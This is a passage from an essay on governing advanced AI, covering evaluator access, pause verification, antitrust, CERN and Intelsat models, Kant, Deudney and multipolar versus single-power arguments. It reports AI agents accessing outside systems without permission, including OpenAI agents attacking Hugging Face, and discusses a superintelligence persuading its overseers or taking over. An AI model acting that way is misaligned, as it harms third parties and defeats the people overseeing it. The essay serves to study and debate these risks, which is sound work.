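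Hugging Face, the victim, found out about the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then let in three investigators from outside nonprofits, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. They published their report on 26 August.

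The investigators in July wrote an honest and useful report, but they depended on OpenAI for access and had no authority to award Hugging Face compensation or tell OpenAI to change its methods. They were like a respected neighbour whom Ben's agency asks to look round its stable for a few days after finding Anna's horse there. The neighbour can't order anyone to return the horse. Hugging Face also had no agreement with OpenAI that named a judge.

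OpenAI's competitors were in no position to judge it either. Amodei wrote that every developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident as well, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A court of developers would have had trouble finding a judge that had no incidents of its own. This arguably makes agreement easier, since companies that expect to be defendants as often as accusers have a reason to want fair rules.

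The Hugging Face case eventually reached a state court with the power to impose a remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Outside evaluators had established some of the facts, but nothing acted as a shared court.

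Under the later agreements, embedded evaluators might have noticed the agents' behaviour while the test was running, and they would have known the company's systems well enough to need less than six days to find their way around. But they still could have referred the case only to the public and the government.

### Why an agreement to slow down might not last

A developer that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time. It risks much more by agreeing to slow down, because the first developer to break the agreement may gain a lead that the others can't close.

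How much a developer gains by secretly breaking a pause depends on how soon the others find out. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and all the developers stop except one, which secretly carries on. If the others find out after five weeks, about the time between OpenAI's discovery of its agents' attack and the outside report on it, that developer is a little over 20 per cent ahead. If they find out after a year, it is eight times ahead. A secret training run would probably be harder to find than an attack that its victim had already announced. Embedded evaluators therefore matter more to a pause than their lack of authority suggests. They do not need to punish anyone, as long as they can warn the other developers within weeks and their contracts allow it. An evaluator who may publish only after a long company review is much less useful for this purpose.

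They also need to know whether they are checking for a pause on releases or on research. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anyone can check a pause on releases by looking at what is on sale. But such a pause would not stop a developer from using a secret model to build a better one, the danger that most worries Amodei. Checking a pause on research means counting chips and reading training logs inside the company.

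Risk reports are another possible check, but their value depends on the company's willingness to write them honestly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant developer couldn't easily game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy for its own use.

Developers outside the agreement limit how long it can last, even if every member is honest. If outsiders are four months behind and the members stop completely, the outsiders draw level in four months. If the members go on at half speed, it takes eight months, and at three-quarters speed sixteen. In general, with a lead of L months and members working at a fraction s of their normal speed, the outsiders catch up after

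L / (1 − s)

months. This helps to explain why Amodei asks for a slower pace and rejects a pause. The formula is probably too gloomy, because followers who copy the leaders would slow down too.

The outsiders include American companies as well as Chinese ones. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD were at the White House on the day of the accord but did not sign it. Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, so the agreements have different members.

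No developer has visibly slowed down to set an example either. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This did not break the commitment Anthropic made in September, which was only to admit evaluators. But it is what one would expect from a company that wants everyone to slow down and does not want to go first.

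Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether safety might justify less competition, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers that agreed among themselves to delay larger models might have to make much the same argument. They could more safely agree on how to test a model, because common technical standards usually leave companies free to compete.

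The antitrust concern is reasonable, because agencies that can punish a member for breaking a safety rule could also punish it for cutting prices. An agreement not to train larger models for a year would also save every member the cost of training them.

Amodei accepted in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. If Congress limited the pace of development, each company would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, prevent AI systems from improving themselves without limit, and control the pace of development more generally. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had already called in June for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous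 models, as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

That would bind the companies that did not sign, give the evaluators somewhere to send their findings and remove the legal risk. But the American government would then be the final judge, and the developers would be regulated firms instead of members of a federation. Something similar could have happened to Nozick's agencies if a state had already existed alongside their shared court.

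### Joint projects among states

A law in one country does not change the rivalry between countries. States might address that rivalry by building advanced AI together, and two models for this are popular. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI" in 2025. The same year, Forethought suggested that a project to build AGI could learn from Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites.

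CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, was founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Members can leave with about a year's notice. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

CERN's rules suit a laboratory whose discoveries give no member power over another. A project to build AGI could not publish everything, because its most important result might be a weapon. It would also be hard to persuade the United States to accept equal votes, since it already has the strongest developers and would have no more say than Belgium. CERN is a better model for joint research on how to keep AI under control, because the results of that research are meant to be published.

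Intelsat began in 1964 with a problem more like this one. The United States was far ahead in satellites but wanted partners. Votes depended on investment, and the American share began at 61 per cent. But major decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member had, so the Americans could block anything but needed support from some of the others to pass a major decision. The founders started work under these interim terms and left the permanent ones for later.

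The permanent terms, in force from 1973, were less favourable to the United States. No member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three of the governors, however small their shares. The second route matters because, under a plain two-thirds rule, a member with 40 per cent can block every decision, including one to stop that member from misusing the project. With the second route, it can block a decision only if at least three other governors side with it.

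Ownership is a harder problem for AI than it was for satellites. Intelsat's members owned it in proportion to how much they used it, and nobody could easily seize a satellite in orbit. An AI project's chips would be located in some country, most likely the United States, and the host could send in troops. The host's incentive to seize the project might also grow quickly. Suppose the host, like the agency in the earlier example, would give up as much as 45 to keep the peace. If seizing the project's model would be worth 10 to the host today, and this value doubles every four months, it would pass 45 in about nine months. The benefits of membership would have to grow nearly as fast to keep the host loyal. The partners could keep some of the chips in other countries or require several governments' keys to run the model, though the second safeguard depends on hardware that nobody has yet shown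 can withstand a determined government.

Exit raises a similar difficulty. A country that left an AGI project might take a copy of the model and start a rival project from the point the others had reached, whereas a country that leaves CERN takes home its physicists and some knowledge that was already public. The members could prevent this by not letting any single government hold a copy of the model, or they could forbid leaving. If they used arms to enforce that ban, the project would become something close to a state.

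Powers outside a federation can form a rival, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members had agreed to consult it before setting up international satellite systems that might seriously harm its business, and this agreement protected its position for a time. In the 1980s the United States, its strongest member, began to allow private competitors, which helped to end the monopoly it had done most to create. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Competition in satellites merely lowered prices, but if an AGI project broke up in the same way, its members would be back in a race with much better AI than they had at the start.

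A serious objection is that the project, even if it holds together, would itself become the dominant agency. To end the race, it would have to be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI, and it would need a way to stop anyone who tried to build a rival. It would then be like a shared court that can defeat all its members combined. The members may have joined as equals and may still vote, but whoever controls the project controls them. A coalition with enough votes could use the AI against the minority, and after that it would no longer need votes to stay in control.

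Supporters can answer that a power with many governments on its board is safer than one backed by a single government. That is plausible as long as the voting rules hold, and they are easiest to maintain while each member still has something the others need, such as chips or electricity, or an army that the project's AI cannot yet defeat. A weaker project, limited to safety research and inspection, would leave members that protection but also let them keep racing each other to develop AI.

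## Whether several powers are better than one

Even if several powers could permanently keep one another in check, people might still be safer under one. A single power has no rival to fight or race against, but nobody can stop it if it turns on the people it rules. Philosophers weighed this trade-off long before anyone thought of AI.

### Kant's league of free states

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), began with a state of nature, as Nozick later did. He argued that states with no judge above them are always in a condition of war, even when they are not fighting, because each judges its own case and may attack when it likes. Individuals escape this condition by founding a state, but Kant wanted states to form only a league, which would protect its members' freedom without the power to make laws for them or force them to obey.

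One of Kant's objections to a single world state was conceptual. In a state, a superior makes laws and everyone else obeys them, so nations with a common lawgiver would become one nation, but Kant was asking how separate nations should live together. Modern federations weaken this argument. Swiss cantons have their own courts, police and taxes, although the federal government controls the army. A world authority could similarly control armed force and leave most other matters to the nations.

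He also argued that nobody may force a state into a larger legal order, because it already has a lawful constitution at home. A man in the state of nature has none, so his neighbour may make him either accept a common law or move away. But good courts at home do nothing for the foreigners a state harms. Similarly, a protective agency can try its own clients fairly and still mistakenly send its guards against an outsider.

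Kant's practical argument against a single world power has held up better. In a supplement to *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that separate states, even hostile ones, are preferable to one power that outgrows the rest and becomes a universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a soulless despotism eventually collapses into anarchy.

Kant ranked the league below a world republic and above a universal monarchy. He wrote that states should in theory form a world republic, but since they refuse, they have to make do with a "negative surrogate", an alliance that prevents war but might fail at any time.

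Advanced AI could undermine Kant's practical argument. A government that could watch everyone and send obedient machines anywhere would lose little control with distance. It might then rule the whole world efficiently, which Kant thought impossible, but if it were despotic, it would also be much less likely to collapse.

Automated warfare could also weaken Kant's hopes for the league. He expected republics to avoid war because the citizens who decide on it must fight it, pay for it and repair the damage, whereas a monarch keeps his banquets and hunts. If machines do the fighting, citizens lose one of these reasons for caution, though they would still have to pay, and an enemy could still bomb their cities.

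### Deudney's union without a master

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, looked for an arrangement stronger than Kant's league but short of a universal monarchy. He argued that people risk violence from their neighbours when there is no government and from their rulers when the government is strong, and that a remedy for one danger often brings on the other. He used the word "negarchy" for an arrangement that prevents both, in which the members of a union restrain one another and the centre.

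The size of the union depends on how far weapons reach. Two villages need common restraints if they can raid each other, which villages on different continents once could not do. Nuclear missiles can reach every country, so some restraints now have to be worldwide. AI agents that work across borders give people a similar reason to want common rules.

Deudney's main example of such a union is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, and several branches shared the federal government's powers. The federal army was small, with about 16,000 soldiers on the eve of the Civil War in a country of 31 million people.

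When the southern states tried to leave the union, the federal government raised an army of more than two million and became the dominant power that the union was meant to do without. Until then, the weakness of the central government had left the southern states free to hold nearly four million people in slavery. Limits on central power protect the member states of a union, but they can leave people within a member state with no one to protect them from that state.

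Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in a 2024 article in *Isonomia Quarterly*, which treats control of such an AI as a constitutional problem as well as an engineering one. Rendall and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the view that the first to build superintelligence could take over the world. By Deudney's reasoning, a union would have to stop any member from building an AI to dominate the others, and stop its own officials from turning a joint project into such an AI. The union might give one body control of the chips, another the right to issue orders and a third the power to switch the system off.

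Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* also takes the American constitution as a model for AI. The framers gave each official only as much power as the job required, set institutions against one another and accepted slower government. They wanted to avoid tyranny rather than design the best possible government, and the Foresight Institute thinks people would do extraordinarily well just to avoid the worst outcomes of AI.

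A legislature can check a president partly because its members are about as clever as he is and can follow what he is doing. An AI far more capable than its overseers might persuade one of them to side with it, or finish its plan before they could meet. Human institutions alone would probably not be enough to check such an AI, so the checks would have to include other AIs.

### Ten AIs with a one-in-ten chance each

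Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment in favour of having many AIs. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of living under a friendly one. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be friendly, so people will have some advocates. They tentatively conclude that several AIs would be safer than one.

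If each of ten AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, for example because every developer uses the same training method, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If these two cases are equally likely, it is about 38 per cent. Developers borrow so much from one another that ten AIs from ten companies may provide far fewer than ten independent chances.

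The argument also depends on a friendly minority being able to protect people. The table shows how quickly the advantage of ten independent AIs disappears if more than one friendly AI is needed to do so.

| Friendly AIs needed to protect people | Chance of having enough among ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.01% |

If three friendly AIs are needed, people would do better with a single AI that has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly. As the number of AIs grows, the chance of having enough friendly ones moves closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Among a hundred independent AIs, the chance of at least five friendly ones is 98 per cent, but the chance of at least twenty is 0.2 per cent. With many AIs, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is enough for a tenth of them to be friendly.

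Whether several powers are better than one depends on how they settle their conflicts. Suppose the nine unfriendly AIs unite against the friendly one, and all ten put equal effort into the fight. Hirshleifer's formula gives the friendly one a quarter of the resources if the decisiveness parameter is 0.5, but only about 1 per cent if it is 2. A quarter of the world's resources could support everyone alive comfortably. Even 1 per cent might, if advanced AI made the world rich enough, but people would have to survive the fighting first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs were friendly.

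They also suggest that people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. In the balance-of-power model of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, if two AIs each have 49.5 per cent of the strength, a side with the remaining 1 per cent can decide which of them wins. If the AIs have 55 and 44 per cent, the stronger wins whichever side it joins. People could therefore rely on this influence only while the strongest AIs remained almost equal.

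The thought experiment favours a single AI if AIs usually turn out well but one bad one can ruin everything. If each AI has an independent 90 per cent chance of being friendly, ten AIs are all friendly only 35 per cent of the time. A large population of AIs would be very dangerous if one could release a plague that the others could not stop. The case for having many AIs is strongest where defence is easy, and it can't rest on the number of friendly AIs alone.

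### The case for one authority

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *Superintelligence*, he says this agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI or even a set of worldwide rules with effective enforcement, as long as it can solve the major global coordination problems. In these problems, each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. One example is an arms race that both sides would rather end. An authority above them could order both to stop and enforce the order.

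Separate states have solved some of these problems without a single dominant power. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually ratified, phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But companies had affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so governments gained little by cheating. They might gain a great deal by cheating on an AI agreement, which makes Bostrom's argument stronger for AI than for the ozone layer.

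His definition also includes some federations. If a shared court can stop every member from starting a war or training a forbidden model, the world has a singleton, even though the members keep their own governments. The argument shows that some decisions may need a common authority, but it is no reason to give those decisions to one country, company or machine.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if rival AIs would keep fighting, people might be safer taking a one-time gamble on a single AI. The same reasoning applies to rival governments. Suppose that a single world power has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that several powers have a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic war in each decade. The cumulative risk of war overtakes the risk of tyranny after about 110 years. If the powers learn to manage their rivalry and the 2 per cent risk halves every decade,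 the cumulative risk levels off at about 4 per cent.

Having a single power may also mean taking a new gamble with each ruler. If each new ruler has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a tyrant whom nobody can remove, the chance that at least one of the first five becomes one is 67 per cent. An AI ruler that never died or changed its mind would avoid these successions, but any mistake in its values would be permanent.

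Moving to a single power is itself dangerous because it gives rivals a reason to attack first. The Foresight Institute adds that this danger exists even if the AI they fear is impossible, as long as people believe it is possible. Everyone would face the risk of such a war before a single authority could bring any benefits.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a coalition of democracies led by the United States to build superintelligence first. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, and that a technological lead of decades wins wars. In 1991 an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

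Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power too, for example by sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones. Fearon disputes claims of this kind. If China could still destroy American cities, the United States could not use a lead in AI to impose rules on it.

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete seriously, because it builds power stations faster than the United States and could steal American methods. He thinks a safety treaty would fail, since a country that broke it might win everything within months. Rendall and colleagues are less pessimistic about agreements, because AGI could help countries monitor arms control and might even let them make binding commitments. But these tools may arrive too late, because countries would need the treaty before they had an AI good enough to police it.

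His most attractive argument is that a lead gives a country time for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controls its AI, whereas one two months ahead would have to rush. He is right that a longer lead allows more time, but a six-month stop requires a lead of more than six months, and Epoch AI estimated the lead over the best open models at only about four months. The United States would have to widen its lead first, and racing to do so could mean giving up the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

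He wants the United States, once it is ahead, to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept its safety rules, as he says it did with nuclear technology. The nuclear precedent is less helpful to him than he thinks, because two rivals with a common interest reached an agreement that American dominance had not achieved. When only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

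The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) objects that a democracy which centralises AI to beat China gives up its own advantage, the variety of a free society. An authoritarian government gives up nothing at home by centralising, but it can't copy that variety without losing control. This is a good argument against a single government project but a weaker one against an American lead, since several American companies could stay ahead of China while competing with one another.

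The whole plan carries a risk of permanent tyranny. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot soldiers, mass surveillance and accurate lie detectors to make rebellion impossible, and that the regime might never end. He trusts the American constitution to prevent this at home. But American presidents are restrained partly because soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders, and robots that always obey would remove this protection in Washington as well as in Beijing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the great dangers, alongside a takeover by the AI itself.

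A democracy is still the better choice of the two, because it starts with courts, elections and a free press, through which people might demand safeguards in time. This advantage lasts only if those safeguards apply to the AI before it stops needing the people who now enforce them.

### Leaving and consenting

If the world has two blocs instead of one ruler, a country that dislikes one leader can in principle turn to the other, but its people have much less choice. A client of one of Nozick's agencies can switch firms or move to another agency's territory, but a Malaysian who dislikes American chip rules has to persuade her government to change sides or another country to let her in. According to the United Nations, only about 3.7 per cent of the world's people lived outside their country of birth in 2024. Even Kant, who wanted a law of world citizenship, gave foreigners a right to visit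 without being treated as enemies, but no right to stay.

She can still choose some things, such as running a Chinese model on her own computer, but not which chips her country may import or who will defend it.

Consent is a harder problem. Kant held that no state may acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people, not property. Two great powers that divided up the world's smaller countries by treaty would violate the spirit of this rule, even if they annexed none of them. Kant also defined freedom as obeying only laws to which one could have consented. A government may agree to join a bloc with its voters' approval, but those voters have no part in choosing the American president or the Chinese leadership, who can change the terms afterwards.

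A country's ability to switch to a rival bloc limits how harsh its bloc leader's terms can be. Like a protective agency, the leader can demand about as much as its rival would, plus whatever it would cost the country to switch. If the two powers' chips and software become incompatible, switching costs more and the leader can demand more. A single world power would not face this limit, because countries would have no rival to join.

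| | One power | Two blocs | Federation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | None | A country may switch if the rival will take it and its own leader allows it | A member may leave unless the others stop it |
| Consent | Depends on how the power arose and whether people can vote | Governments may agree, but citizens have no vote in the leading country | Members agree to the rules, but outsiders do not |
| Risk of war | Rebellion or civil war | War between the blocs, with no third power to restore a balance | Low while members obey, higher if one tries to leave or take over |
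| One reckless member | Nobody outside can stop the ruler | Either leader can endanger everyone | Any member can, unless the others can inspect and stop it |

A federation does best on exit and consent, at least for its members, but it also has the most members who might be reckless. Suppose each developer of advanced AI has a 2 per cent chance every year of an accident that harms the whole world. With two developers, the yearly risk of such an accident is about 4 per cent, and with ten it is about 18 per cent. Ten developers are as safe as one only if inspection cuts each one's risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2 per cent. A single developer would also have no reason to hurry, because it would have no rivals, but no outsider could make it stop if it was careless.

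Inspection helps only if the other members act on what they find, and this depends on how many votes are needed to act. Suppose one of ten members is plainly dangerous, and each of the other nine has an independent 90 per cent chance of voting to stop it. If all nine must agree, they stop it only 39 per cent of the time. If five votes are enough, they almost always stop it, but five members could then also shut down a careful developer because it was ahead of them.
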